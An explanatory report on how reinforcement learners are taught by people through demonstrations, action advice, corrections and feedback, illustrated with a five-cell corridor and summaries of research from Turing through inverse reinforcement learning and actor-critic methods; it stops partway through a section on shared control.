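# How reinforcement learners are taught by people: demonstrations, advice, corrections and feedback in place of a fixed reward

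## Rewards and teaching signals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by acting, receiving numerical rewards and adjusting its behaviour to collect more of them. Normally an engineer writes the rule for handing out rewards before training starts, and the program then practises alone. But a person can take part by showing the program how to do the task, telling it what to do next, overriding it when it goes wrong, or praising and scolding it. This report calls the program the *learner* (most papers say "agent") and the person the *teacher* (often "trainer" or "supervisor"). Anything the teacher does that changes what the learner learns is a *teaching signal*. In some experiments a second program stands in for the person.

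The idea of people teaching machines is about as old as artificial intelligence. In 1950, Alan Turing suggested that one might teach a machine the way one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020), a survey of the field, quotes this passage at the start.

### A corridor of five cells

Researchers usually describe the learner's task as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP has a set of *states* (the situations the learner can be in), a set of *actions*, a rule for how each action changes the state, a *reward function* that gives a number for each state and action, and a discount factor, gamma, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for what happens next. The learner's rule for choosing an action in each state is its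 *policy*.

A small example shows how these fit together. A corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The learner can move left or right, and moving left in cell 0 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 4 earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, or *episode*. Every other move earns nothing. Gamma is 0.9.

The learner tries to maximize the *return*, the sum of future rewards with each reward multiplied by gamma for every step of delay: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. The direct walk from cell 0 earns 0, 0, 0 and then 1, so its return is 0.9³, or 0.729. The best possible return is 0.81 from cell 1, 0.9 from cell 2 and 1 from cell 3. These four returns are the *values* of the cells under the best policy, which is to go right everywhere.

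A *Q-value* is the return the learner can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and follows a given policy from then on. Moving left from cell 2 takes one step and leaves the learner in cell 1 with three moves still to go, so under the best policy its Q-value is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) writes this as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Moving left from cell 2 has an advantage of 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171.

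| Cell | Value | Q-value of right | Q-value of left | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.656 | −0.073 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.656 | −0.154 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | −0.19 |

All the numbers in the table are for a learner that behaves perfectly after the move. An advantage compares an action with what the policy does on average in that state, so it changes when the policy changes. A learner that goes right everywhere except in cell 2, where it always turns left, bounces between cells 1 and 2 forever and earns nothing. Its left turn in cell 2 has an advantage of 0, because that is what it always does there, while moving right there has an advantage of 0.9.

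No learner starts with the table. It has to estimate the numbers from experience, and one standard way of doing so is Q-learning. After each move from state s to state s′ with reward r, the program adjusts its estimate for the action it took:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is a step size between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. Suppose all estimates start at zero and α is 0.5. When the learner first reaches cell 4, its estimate for moving right in cell 3 rises to 0.5, and no other estimate changes. On the next run, its estimate for moving right in cell 2 rises by 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. If the learner walks straight to the goal every time after the first success, its estimate for moving right in cell 0 stays at zero until the fourth successful run.

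*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a reward. Q-learning solves it by passing value backwards one step at a time, which is reliable but slow. A teacher who scolds the learner as soon as it turns left in cell 2 makes most of these steps unnecessary. In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) conjecture that people consider an action's long-term effects when they judge it. For example, a draughts player may wince at a move that loses no piece now but will lose the game later. If so, the learner only has to work out which of its last few actions the teacher was judging. They proposed this to guide design and had not tested it.

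### Why practice alone was not enough

Before any of that can start, the learner has to reach the goal once. Moving at random from cell 0, it needs 20 moves on average to reach cell 4, while the direct walk takes four. If the goal is 20 moves away, the average is 420, which is still tolerable. But if each cell has two ways back and only one forward, the average for the 20-move corridor rises to about 6.3 million.

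Whitehead (1991) proved a general result of this kind for a class of regular state spaces with the corridor's reward scheme, 1 on entering the goal and 0 otherwise. A Q-learner whose estimates all start at zero has no reason to prefer any action until its first success, so it acts at random. When a random action is more likely to lead away from the goal than towards it, the expected time to the first success grows exponentially with the depth of the state space. Whitehead expected many interesting tasks to be like this, such as a robot trying to build an engine by fitting parts together at random. An outside critic who rewards good moves and punishes bad ones reduces the time to at most linear in the number of states, even if the critic comments only occasionally.

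This is a weaker argument for teachers than it looks, because the exponential search comes from a particular way of setting up the problem. Koenig and Simmons (1995), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the same sort of task becomes tractable without a teacher if the engineer gives a small penalty for every action or chooses different starting values. In the corridor, a penalty for each move lowers the estimated value of moves the learner has tried below that of moves it hasn't, so it heads for new ground instead of retracing its steps.

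The number of trials required is still a problem. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, note that a learner may need millions of samples to play one video game well. In a simulator, collecting them takes computing time, which gets cheaper. But a physical robot that acts ten times a second needs a thousand seconds to collect ten thousand samples, however fast its processor. Some trials would do too much damage to run at all. Knox and colleagues point out that a robot car cannot take a thousand attempts to learn to drive on mountain roads, and an investment program cannot learn by recklessly spending its firm's capital. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) had already concluded in *Reinforcement Learning* that highly complex problems require researchers to give up learning from a blank slate and build in some bias, which could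 come from programmers or teachers.

Learners also need teachers because often nobody can write the reward function, a problem that more practice doesn't solve. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A good driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and further away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and doesn't change lanes too often. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither believed they could state the weights with confidence. They report that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

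Adjusting a reward by hand can easily go wrong, even in the corridor. Suppose an engineer wants to encourage progress and adds a reward of 0.2 each time the learner enters cell 2. From cell 2, going on to the goal is worth 0.9. Stepping out of cell 2 and back in forever is worth 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …), or about 0.947, so the best policy under the new reward is never to reach the goal.

### What each signal asks of the teacher

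Teaching signals differ in how much they convey, and also in what a person has to be capable of in order to give them.

| Teaching signal | In the corridor | The teacher must be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The teacher steers from cell 0 to cell 4 while the program records each cell and move | Perform the task |
| Action advice | The learner is in cell 2 and the teacher says "right" | Name a good action in time |
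| Correction | The learner sets off left from cell 2 and the teacher turns it round | Spot the mistake and supply something better |
| Evaluative feedback | The learner has gone left and the teacher presses a button worth −1 | Tell good behaviour from bad |
| Words | "Never turn back" | Put knowledge into a form the learner can use |
| Preference comparison | The teacher watches a clip of a right move and a clip of a left move, and picks the first | Say which of two pieces of behaviour is better |

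Demonstration gives the learner the most information, since it contains a sequence of states with a suitable action for each. It also requires the most from the teacher, who has to stay in control for the whole task, and for some tasks no person can. Knox and colleagues mention robots with more moving parts than a simple interface can handle, and helicopters, which only an expert can fly, even in simulation. Najar and Chetouani add that people with limited mobility may be unable to move a robot's arm through a motion but can still say what it should do.

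In a fast task, the moment for spoken action advice may pass before the teacher finishes giving it, so a demonstration may be more practical despite the effort. A correction comes after the learner has begun to act, so the teacher can stay quiet while things go well. However, the learner has to make the mistake first, which can be dangerous in tasks such as driving on a mountain road.

Evaluative feedback requires the least of the teacher. The teacher need not know how to do the task or which action was right; Zhang and colleagues say only that the teacher must judge the learner's behaviour accurately. But after a −1, the learner still has to find the better action itself. In the corridor there is only one alternative to try, while a robot arm with hundreds of possible movements learns much less from being told that the last one was bad.

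The difficulty of teaching with words depends on when the teacher uses them. A teacher can give a general rule, such as "never turn back", before training and then leave it alone. But the teacher has to foresee the situations in which the rule will apply, and Najar and Chetouani point out that this takes knowledge of the task and of the robot's sensors and motors. Until recently, giving the rule also required a programming language or a painstakingly built parser. Language models have removed much of that requirement, but the teacher still has to work out the right rule.

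Preference comparison is useful when a single behaviour is hard to judge on its own. Few people could say whether one movement of a simulated robot with many joints was good or bad, or score it out of ten, but they can often say which of two clips, each a second or two long, looks better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train language models, relies on such comparisons.

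The literature uses these terms much less consistently than the table does. Najar and Chetouani found papers that use "advice" for rules, instructions, praise and blame, and even demonstrations, and papers that use "feedback" for both judgements and corrections. The meaning of "shaping" varies even more, so two papers on it may have very little in common. In animal training it means rewarding successively better approximations to the desired behaviour, and Knox and colleagues use it in that sense. Many reinforcement-learning papers use it to mean adding an extra reward to the one the environment gives. In *Reinforcement Learning* it means setting easy problems before hard ones, and Najar and Chetouani extend it to any way of feeding advice into the learner.

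### Helping with a reward, or replacing it

In the corridor as described so far, the reward in cell 4 is there whether or not anyone is teaching. A teacher who calls "right" helps the learner find it sooner, while one who calls "left" slows the learner down. But if the learner keeps exploring and the calls eventually lose their influence, it will still learn from the reward to go right. Whitehead's critic works on this principle. The learner stores the critic's verdicts separately from its Q-values, adds the two together to choose an action, and lets old verdicts fade unless the critic repeats them.

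Without the reward, the corridor still has its cells, moves and discount factor, but nothing in the environment makes one cell better than another. Abbeel and Ng write this as MDP\R, a Markov decision process without its reward function R. If a teacher praises every left move, the learner ends up staying in cell 0, and it has succeeded by the only standard available. Knox and colleagues accept that the teacher alone defines the best policy and may choose any behaviour the learner's model can represent. MacGlashan and colleagues likewise assume a teacher who has a target policy in mind and whose feedback replaces a fixed reward function.

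The same button press can be used in either situation, which is probably why papers often confuse the two. The task doesn't determine which situation applies, either. Tetris has a usable score, but Knox and colleagues left it out of the training when they used TAMER, a method that learns to predict the teacher's judgements, to train agents to play the game. They counted cleared lines only to measure how well the trained agents played.

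Some methods meant to speed up learning of a task can also end up replacing it with a new one. The simplest way to combine a teacher with an existing reward is to add the two and have the learner maximise the sum. Najar and Chetouani write this as R′ = R + Rʰ, where Rʰ is the reward the human gives. If a teacher gives 0.2 for each arrival in cell 2 and never stops, the learner will shuttle back and forth for the same reason as it did under the engineer's bonus.

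When there is a fixed reward, an experimenter can measure how many steps the teacher saved and whether the final policy is as good as one learned alone. The learner can also surpass a mediocre teacher, because it learns from the reward as well. In an MDP\R, which has no reward function, the experimenter has to supply a separate measure of performance, and Knox and colleagues expected performance on any such measure to be limited by the information the teacher provides. Zhang and colleagues stress that a learner trained on a teacher's judgements can still become better at the task than the teacher.

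## Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration from cell 0 to cell 4 of the corridor contains four pairs of cell and move, and every move is "right". If the environment gives rewards, the recording also includes the reward of 1 at the end. The learner can treat each pair as a correct answer and copy it, which requires no reward and no practice. It can also treat the whole run as its own experience and work out how good each move was, which requires a recorded reward. Or it can infer the teacher's goal and then practise reaching it.

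### Copying the teacher's actions

Copying a teacher is a form of *supervised learning*, in which a program fits a function to examples of inputs and their correct outputs. Here, each input is a state, and the correct output is the action the teacher took in that state.

A well-known early case is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau, in *ALVINN* (1988), trained the first version without a human driver, using 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the turn that would take the van back to the middle. Harder roads would have needed a far more elaborate picture generator, so Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), trained the network on a person's driving instead. While the person drove, the network received camera images of 30 by 32 pixels, and a program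 kept adjusting it to output the person's current steering direction.

A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recording has no examples of getting back there. Pomerleau made some by shifting and rotating each image in software to produce 14 extra images, in which the van seemed to be up to 1.25 metres to one side or up to 6 degrees off course. A formula supplied the steering that would correct the error. On long straight stretches, the network trained on similar images over and over and lost its ability to take bends, so the program kept a store of 200 images and made room for new ones by discarding old ones with similar steering directions. After about five minutes of a person driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road it had not been trained on.

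The formula produced fourteen of every fifteen steering directions in this training, and for those the driver supplied only the point to aim for. This worked because an engineer can calculate the way back to the middle of a road. In most tasks, nobody can calculate how to recover from an error, and a copied policy that makes a small one drifts into states for which it has no examples. A later method called DAgger tackles this problem by having the teacher label the states the learner itself reaches.

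The network could also learn to rely on the wrong cue. Pomerleau trained it on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along the right-hand side, and it drove well in that direction. On the way back, it swerved from side to side because it had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, which was now on the left.

Sammut, Michie and others used the same idea in a flight simulator and called it *behavioural cloning*. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe the original experiment, from 1992. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, from take-off to landing, and the simulator logged about 90,000 control actions. It paired each action with the aircraft's state a moment earlier, to allow for the pilot's reaction time. A learning program then built decision trees (nested if-then rules) to predict the settings of the four controls. The experimenters divided the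 flight into seven stages by hand and built separate trees for each stage. They also kept each pilot's data separate, because one person may hold altitude with the throttle and another with the elevators.

The clones flew the whole route more smoothly than the pilots they learned from. Michie had already seen this "clean-up effect" in an earlier study. A pilot's slips and over-corrections are inconsistent, so they tend to disappear when the program prunes the decision tree. Bratko (1997) found that clones had succeeded in every domain where researchers had tried them, including aircraft and cranes, and that they sometimes outperformed the people they learned from. But researchers could not be confident that a given set of recordings would produce a working clone, and the clones that worked performed badly when conditions changed.

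Bain and Sammut attributed the brittleness to a lack of goals. A clone's rules specify what to do in a situation but not why, so the clone cannot find another way to achieve the same goal. They tried learning two sets of rules from the recordings, one for what the pilot was aiming at and one for what each control does. For take-off, this reduced the controller from 221 lines of code to 65 and the number of recorded flights needed from 30 to one. Unlike the ordinary clone, however, it could not yet land the aircraft. Two years later, Isaac and Sammut's *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* reported goal-directed clones that could reuse their manoeuvres on a route containing new ones.

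### Replaying a lesson as experience

Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, had three objections to copying:

- The teacher has to produce a great many examples to cover most of the situations the learner will meet.
- When the learner meets a situation it has no good answer for, a teacher has to be there to supply one.
- The teacher has to be an expert, or the learner cannot learn the best policy. Even an expert's action may be wrong for a robot, whose sensors don't pick up everything the person used to decide.

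ALVINN shows that the first objection doesn't always hold, at least where an engineer can create extra examples. The clean-up effect partly answers the third, but pruning removes only careless mistakes, so the clone will still copy any mistake the teacher makes every time.

Lin instead kept the reward and had the learner use it to judge the teacher's actions. The program records each step of the demonstration as a state, an action, the next state and the reward. Lin called the full sequence a *taught lesson*. The learner stores the lesson alongside recordings of its own attempts and repeatedly runs the ordinary learning update on both, working backwards from the last step.

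In the corridor, with the same step size and starting estimates as before, replaying a direct walk backward once raises the estimate for moving right in every cell: to 0.5 in cell 3, 0.225 in cell 2, about 0.101 in cell 1 and about 0.046 in cell 0. Without replay, the learner needed four successful runs before its estimate for cell 0 changed.

Now suppose the teacher walks from cell 0 to 2, back to 1, and then on to 4. The recording contains one left move and one right move from cell 2, so copying it gives no basis for choosing between them. With enough replays, the learner's estimates for cell 2 approach 0.9 for right and 0.729 for left, so it goes right and has learned a better policy than the one it was shown.

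Lin tested this in a simulated world of 25 by 25 cells with 15 pieces of food and four enemies that tended to chase the learner. The learner could see only its surroundings. It received a reward of 0.4 for each piece of food and −1 for dying, whether an enemy caught it or it ran out of energy. Lin made two lessons by playing the game twice, collecting all the food each time. In each of seven runs, the learners practised in 300 randomly generated worlds, and Lin tested them on 50 others.

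The task had two versions. In the easier one, the learner moved north, south, east or west, and anything it learned about one direction carried over to the other three. The lessons made a negligible difference in this version. In the harder one, the learner moved forward, back, left or right relative to the way it was facing, and had to learn about each separately. There the lessons made learning noticeably faster, but the final level of performance was not significantly different. Lin compared taught learners with learners that already replayed their own attempts, and in the easier version replay alone had produced most of the possible improvement. A beginner also finds food by accident fairly often in this task, so a teacher has little to add.

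A robot that had to dock with its battery charger gained much more from teaching. Docking meant driving into the charger hard enough to make a tight connection. Without a teacher, the robot soon learned to avoid obstacles, so it never touched the charger and never learned to dock. After Lin showed it how to dock from one starting position, it could learn the task, and after four lessons it learned quickly. More practice would probably not have helped the untaught robot, because avoiding obstacles kept it away from the reward.

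### What a demonstration can give the learner

A reinforcement learner may store a policy, value estimates, and a *model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Schaal (1997), in *Learning From Demonstration*, tested which of these are worth initializing from a demonstration before practice starts.

One task was to swing a simulated pendulum upright and keep it there. The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the learner had to rock it back and forth to build up enough momentum without overshooting. A teacher supplied five successful attempts. When Schaal used them to set the initial policy, the learner could swing the pendulum up straight away, but it took as long as an untaught learner to learn to balance it. Using the demonstrations to set the initial value estimates didn't help, and neither did using them to set the model when the learner used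 the model only to choose its next action.

The result changed when the learner also practised on the model, running five simulated attempts after each real one. With a model fitted to the demonstration, it needed only two or three real attempts to swing the pendulum up and balance it reliably. A value estimate depends on everything that might happen later, including in states the teacher never visited, and the teacher's five good attempts cover few of those states. The pendulum's physics is simpler and doesn't depend on the policy, so a short recording can be enough to learn it.

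Schaal's other task, balancing a pole on a cart, was much easier to teach. Near the upright position, a good controller is a weighted sum of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Thirty seconds of demonstration at 60 samples per second gives 1,800 data points for estimating the four weights. In simulation, the learner succeeded on its first attempt whether it learned a policy or a model from the demonstration.

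On a real robot arm, only the model of how the pole moves could be learned reliably from a demonstration. The robot watched a person balance a pole for 30 seconds, but its vision lagged by about 120 milliseconds, and people balance poles partly by using information that a camera cannot see. A policy extracted from the recording could therefore easily drop the pole. The recording did show how the pole responds to the hand's movement, and from that the robot learned to balance it in a single attempt, compared with 10 to 20 without a demonstration. The method also worked with different poles and different demonstrators from the laboratory.

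Abbeel and Ng later proved that, for certain classes of environment, this approach comes close to the person's performance. According to *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a blog post on their 2005 paper, the learner records a person controlling the machine, fits a model, finds the best policy for the model and tries it out. If the policy fails, the learner adds the new data and repeats the process. Ng's group used demonstrations in this way to get a helicopter to fly upside down.

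### Inferring what the teacher is trying to do

The replay and model-based methods above all need a reward function. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner looks for a reward function that would explain the teacher's behaviour.

Many reward functions always fit the same demonstrations. A teacher who walks straight to cell 4 may receive a reward of 1 there, or a reward of 50. The teacher may instead receive no reward in cell 4 but a penalty for each move until the episode ends. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, since every policy is then equally good. The differences matter when the environment changes. If someone opens a second exit just to the left of cell 0, a learner avoiding penalties will leave through it, while one seeking the reward in cell 4 will still walk right.

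Abbeel and Ng found a way to perform as well as the teacher without settling which reward is the true one. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features* of the state, such as being in the right-hand lane or having just hit another car. The weights are unknown. For any policy π, they add up how much of each feature the learner can expect to encounter, with the usual discount:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

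Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and μ(π) is the policy's *feature expectations*. If the weights are w, the expected return is w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return whatever the weights are. If their feature expectations are within a distance ε of each other, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, their returns differ by at most ε. The learner therefore only has to match the teacher's feature expectations, which it can estimate by averaging over the demonstrations.

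The algorithm does this in rounds:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights for which the teacher beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is no more than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

At the end, at least one policy in the collection does nearly as well as the teacher under the true reward. A person can test the policies and choose one, or the program can mix them. Suppose gamma is 0.9 and the teacher's feature expectations are 7 for the right lane and 3 for the middle lane. A policy that always keeps right gets 10 and 0, and one that always keeps to the middle gets 0 and 10. Using the first policy for 70% of trips and the second for the rest matches the teacher's 7 and 3 exactly. But this learner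 never changes lanes during a trip, while the teacher may have done so constantly. If lane changes matter, the features have to include them.

The weights the algorithm finds along the way may differ from the teacher's. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post comparing the algorithm with a later proposal, describes step 2 as training a classifier to tell the teacher from the learner's policies so far, and step 4 as searching for a policy that the classifier labels as the teacher. Finding a policy that passes this test is enough for the guarantee, but someone who wanted to know what the teacher values, or to reuse the reward elsewhere, would need more.

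Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds and the number of demonstrations required depend on the number of features, k, and not on the number of states. To come within ε of the teacher with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. With the two lanes as features, gamma at 0.9, ε at 1 (a tenth of the largest possible return) and δ at 0.05, that comes to about 1,750. In practice far fewer will often do. In their driving simulator, one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced every style recognisably from that single recording.

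One of the styles was to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm gave collisions a positive weight for this style and a negative weight for the careful one. The learned policy for hitting cars matched the teacher only loosely in places. Its collision score was slightly higher than the teacher's (0.13 against 0.12), and it spent less time in the middle lane (0.32 against 0.47). Abbeel and Ng had no true reward for scoring these policies, and they picked each one by inspection from 30 rounds of training.

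They made a more exact comparison in a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions, a few of which had rewards. Their learner came close to the teacher's performance after a handful of demonstrations, while a program that copied the teacher's action in each cell needed many more. The copying program had to see the teacher in thousands of different cells, whereas their learner had at most 64 weights to work out. Part of the advantage, however, came from giving their learner a complete description of how moves change the state, which the copying program did not use.

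Real demonstrations are less consistent than a simulated expert's, so *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* takes a probabilistic approach. Among all the ways of behaving that match the teacher's features, the method selects the most random one. It can then treat a teacher's occasional choice of a worse road as simply less likely.

### How many demonstrations are enough

Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues (2010), in *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes*, returned to tasks where the learner can see the reward and asked how often a teacher has to step in. The learner attempts the task, and if it does worse than the teacher would have, the teacher may demonstrate from the same starting point. The demonstration, which they call a *trace*, includes the rewards, so the learner doesn't have to guess the teacher's aim.

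A single demonstration can spare a learner a long search. For example, a combination lock with 20 two-way switches has 1,048,576 settings, and a failed attempt reveals almost nothing about the right one, but a learner that has seen the lock opened once can open it. If some of the switches don't matter, the learner may need more demonstrations to find that out, but never more than 20 in total.

Walsh and colleagues proved that, for a wide range of environments, the number of useful traces grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The learner always follows the plan that is best according to its model, so it predicts at least as much reward from its own plan as from the teacher's. If it gets roughly the reward it predicted but still does clearly worse than the teacher, its model must undervalue the teacher's plan, and the trace will very probably contain a step that the model predicts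 wrongly. If it doesn't get the reward it predicted, its own attempt probably contains such a step. Either way, it has a mistake to correct. In the environments covered by the proof, it can make only a limited number of mistakes, so eventually it must do about as well as the teacher.

The learners in these experiments needed few traces. A simulated taxi learned to pick up and deliver a passenger from four to seven. A learner stacking three blocks needed only one from a perfect teacher. When the teacher chose unreliable actions half the time, the block-stacking learner took longer but still reached the best policy. A person also taught a Lego robot a version of the taxi task by driving it. The robot needed five traces and 159 steps of learning when it already knew how walls affected its movement, and ten traces and 516 steps when it did not.

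These learners started with the form of their world's rules built in, and the Lego robot also had a list of every condition it might meet. A robot that has to learn from camera images starts with no comparable knowledge, so we can't use these counts to estimate how many demonstrations it would need.

The arrangement can also waste the teacher's time. A learner that assumes untried actions will fail never explores, so the teacher has to show it things it could easily have found out by itself. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (2011), had the learner report the return it expected before each attempt. The teacher demonstrates only if that figure is well below what the teacher could achieve. A learner that expects too much can be left alone, since it will try its plan and discover the error. One that expects too little has no reason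 to try anything better. (Clouse had earlier built a learner that asked for help one action at a time.)

With this rule, the block-stacking learner usually needed only one trace. The trace taught it the conditions under which each action works, which it could hardly have found alone, and it learned the actions' success rates through practice. In another test, the learner lost 5 points per step while a monster was alive and gained 2 for each berry it picked. The teacher was an excellent hunter but ignored the berries. The learner ended up doing both, having learned to hunt from the teacher and discovered the berries by itself.

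In 2025 and 2026, training for language models and robots still usually starts with demonstrations, which the learner mostly copies. Developers train a language model to reproduce example answers written by people or other models before any training on human preferences. Robot developers record people operating robot arms by remote control and train a network to predict the movements. Reinforcement learning often follows in both fields. The copied policy then gives the learner a starting point, as it did for Schaal's pendulum, where the learner could swing the pendulum up at once but still needed practice to balance it.

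## Action advice and the learner that asks for help

A demonstration covers a whole task, including the parts the learner could have managed alone. With action advice, the learner does the task itself and the teacher only occasionally tells it which action to take. Most research on action advice is about how to decide when to give it. The decision can be made by the teacher, who knows the task, or by the learner, whose estimates give some indication of what it has and hasn't learned.

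### The learning apprentice

Programs that learned from an expert's individual steps existed before anyone combined them with reinforcement learning. In the 1980s, many engineers were building *expert systems*, which solve problems using rules obtained from specialists, and getting the rules was the slow part. Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg (1985), in *LEAP*, proposed the *learning apprentice*, a program that picks up new rules while specialists use it for their ordinary work.

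LEAP, a learning apprentice still in development at the time, helped engineers design integrated circuits. A design begins with a goal, such as a circuit that performs a certain function, and each step replaces a goal with smaller ones. When the user contributed a step, LEAP turned it into a rule for later designs. Dietterich, Flann and Wilkins call this technique *explanation-based learning* in *A Summary of Machine Learning Papers From IJCAI-85*. The program uses a theory of the subject to work out why the step is correct. It keeps the facts the explanation depends on as the conditions of the new rule and drops the other details, so a single step can yield a general rule. A learning apprentice could also interrupt the expert with questions when it had difficulty. Dietterich and colleagues thought learning apprentices were perhaps the most significant new development at that year's conference.

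A reinforcement learner usually has no theory to explain why a step is good. If the teacher says "right" in cell 2 of the corridor, the learner cannot work out why, so it learns nothing about cell 1 from the advice. But its reward lets it find out over time whether the advice was good.

### From a stuck learner to an unsure one

In *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning*, Clouse and Utgoff (1992) had a person advise a reinforcement learner while it practised. They had also worked on learning from an expert's preferences between states. The 1992 paper and Clouse's later thesis are hard to obtain, so the descriptions below come from papers that discuss them.

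According to Baroglio, in *Exploiting Qualitative Knowledge to Enhance Skill Acquisition*, the person watched the learner and suggested an action when it got stuck, which the learner carried out before going on learning. Sheppard and Salzberg (1994), in *Bootstrapping Memory-Based Learning with Genetic Algorithms*, add that when performance stopped improving, the method reset the learner's *eligibility traces* before the teacher supplied any actions. These traces are a fading record of the learner's recent choices that determines how much credit or blame each one gets for the next reward. Presumably, the reset kept the learner's earlier unsuccessful choices from sharing the credit for a success the teacher brought about.

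In this scheme the teacher has to watch constantly, even during long stretches when the learner needs no help. Baroglio objected that in many tasks a person cannot do this, because the learner is reacting to forces and speeds that change too fast for anyone to follow.

Clouse (1996), in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, gave the decision to the learner, which asks for an action when it is unsure. To measure how sure it is, the learner subtracts the smallest Q-value in the current state from the largest:

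I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, credit Clouse with this measure, which they write as I(s). If the spread is below a threshold, the learner asks for advice. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) describe how the learner then takes the advised action and updates its Q-values as it would after an action of its own.

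The teacher could now be a program instead of a person. In 1995, Clouse presented "Learning from an automated training agent" at the workshop *Agents that Learn from Other Agents*.

### What a small spread means

Suppose the learner in the corridor asks for help whenever the spread is below 0.1. As before, its estimates start at zero and the step size is 0.5. After its first success, it walks straight to the goal each time, following the teacher's advice whenever it asks for help. The last column of the table is for a learner that has also explored the left moves until all its estimates are accurate.

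| Cell | Spread after one success | Spread after three successes | Spread with accurate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.073 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.154 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.171 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.19 |

At first the measure works well. After one success, the learner asks for advice in cells 0, 1 and 2, where it has learned nothing yet, but not in cell 3. After three successes, it asks only in cell 0.

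But the fully trained learner also asks in cell 0, and always will, even though it has learned to go right. The spread there is small because moving left in cell 0 leaves the learner where it is and wastes only one step, while moving left anywhere else wastes two. A small spread can mean that the learner hasn't yet learned which action is better, or that it has and the difference is slight. In a longer corridor with equal rewards at both ends, the spread in the middle cell would stay at zero however long the learner trained.

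A lower threshold of 0.05 would solve the problem in cell 0, but only for this corridor. If the reward in cell 4 were 50 instead of 1, every spread would be 50 times as large. Whoever sets the threshold needs to know roughly how much reward depends on the choice of action, which is part of what the learner is supposed to find out.

A large spread can also be misleading. Suppose another exit, to the left of cell 0, has a reward of 0.3, and the learner finds it first. Its estimate for moving left in cell 0 rises to 0.15, while its estimate for moving right, which it hasn't tried, is still zero. The spread is now above 0.1, so the learner doesn't ask for advice, even though going right is worth 0.729.

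### Sharing control of a ship

In the corridor, either the learner or the teacher chooses the move. When the action is a number, such as a steering angle, a program can blend the two choices. Rosenstein and Barto (2002), in *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture*, did this with the formula

a = k(a_A + a_E) + (1 − k)a_S

Here a_A is the learner's own action, a_E is a random variation that lets it explore, and a_S is the teacher's action. The weight k runs from 0, where the teacher has full control, to 1, where the learner does. It can differ from state to state. A learner that controls k can lower it to ask for help, and a teacher that controls k can lower it to take over.

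The learner has two parts, which is why its design is called *actor-critic*. The actor stores the policy, and the critic estimates the value V(s) of each state. After every step, the program calculates a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If δ is positive, the step turned out better than the critic's estimate, and if δ is negative, it turned out worse. The program then adjusts the actor's parameters w:

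w ← w + α[kδa_E + (1 − k)(a_S − a_A)]∇π_A(s)

The last factor, the gradient of the policy, shows how each parameter affects the action in this state. The first term in the brackets is reinforcement learning. If the random variation led to a better result than expected, the learner's action shifts in the direction of that variation, and if the result was worse, it shifts the other way. The second term is copying, which moves the learner's action towards the teacher's. So k sets both who is in control and which kind of learning dominates, with the learner mostly copying where the teacher does most of the steering.

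Rosenstein and Barto contrast this with the 1992 method and with a similar one that Benbrahim and Franklin developed independently for a walking robot. In their notation, which they base on an equation from Benbrahim and Franklin, the older update is essentially

w ← w + α[kδa_E + (1 − k)δ(a_S − a_A)]∇π_A(s)

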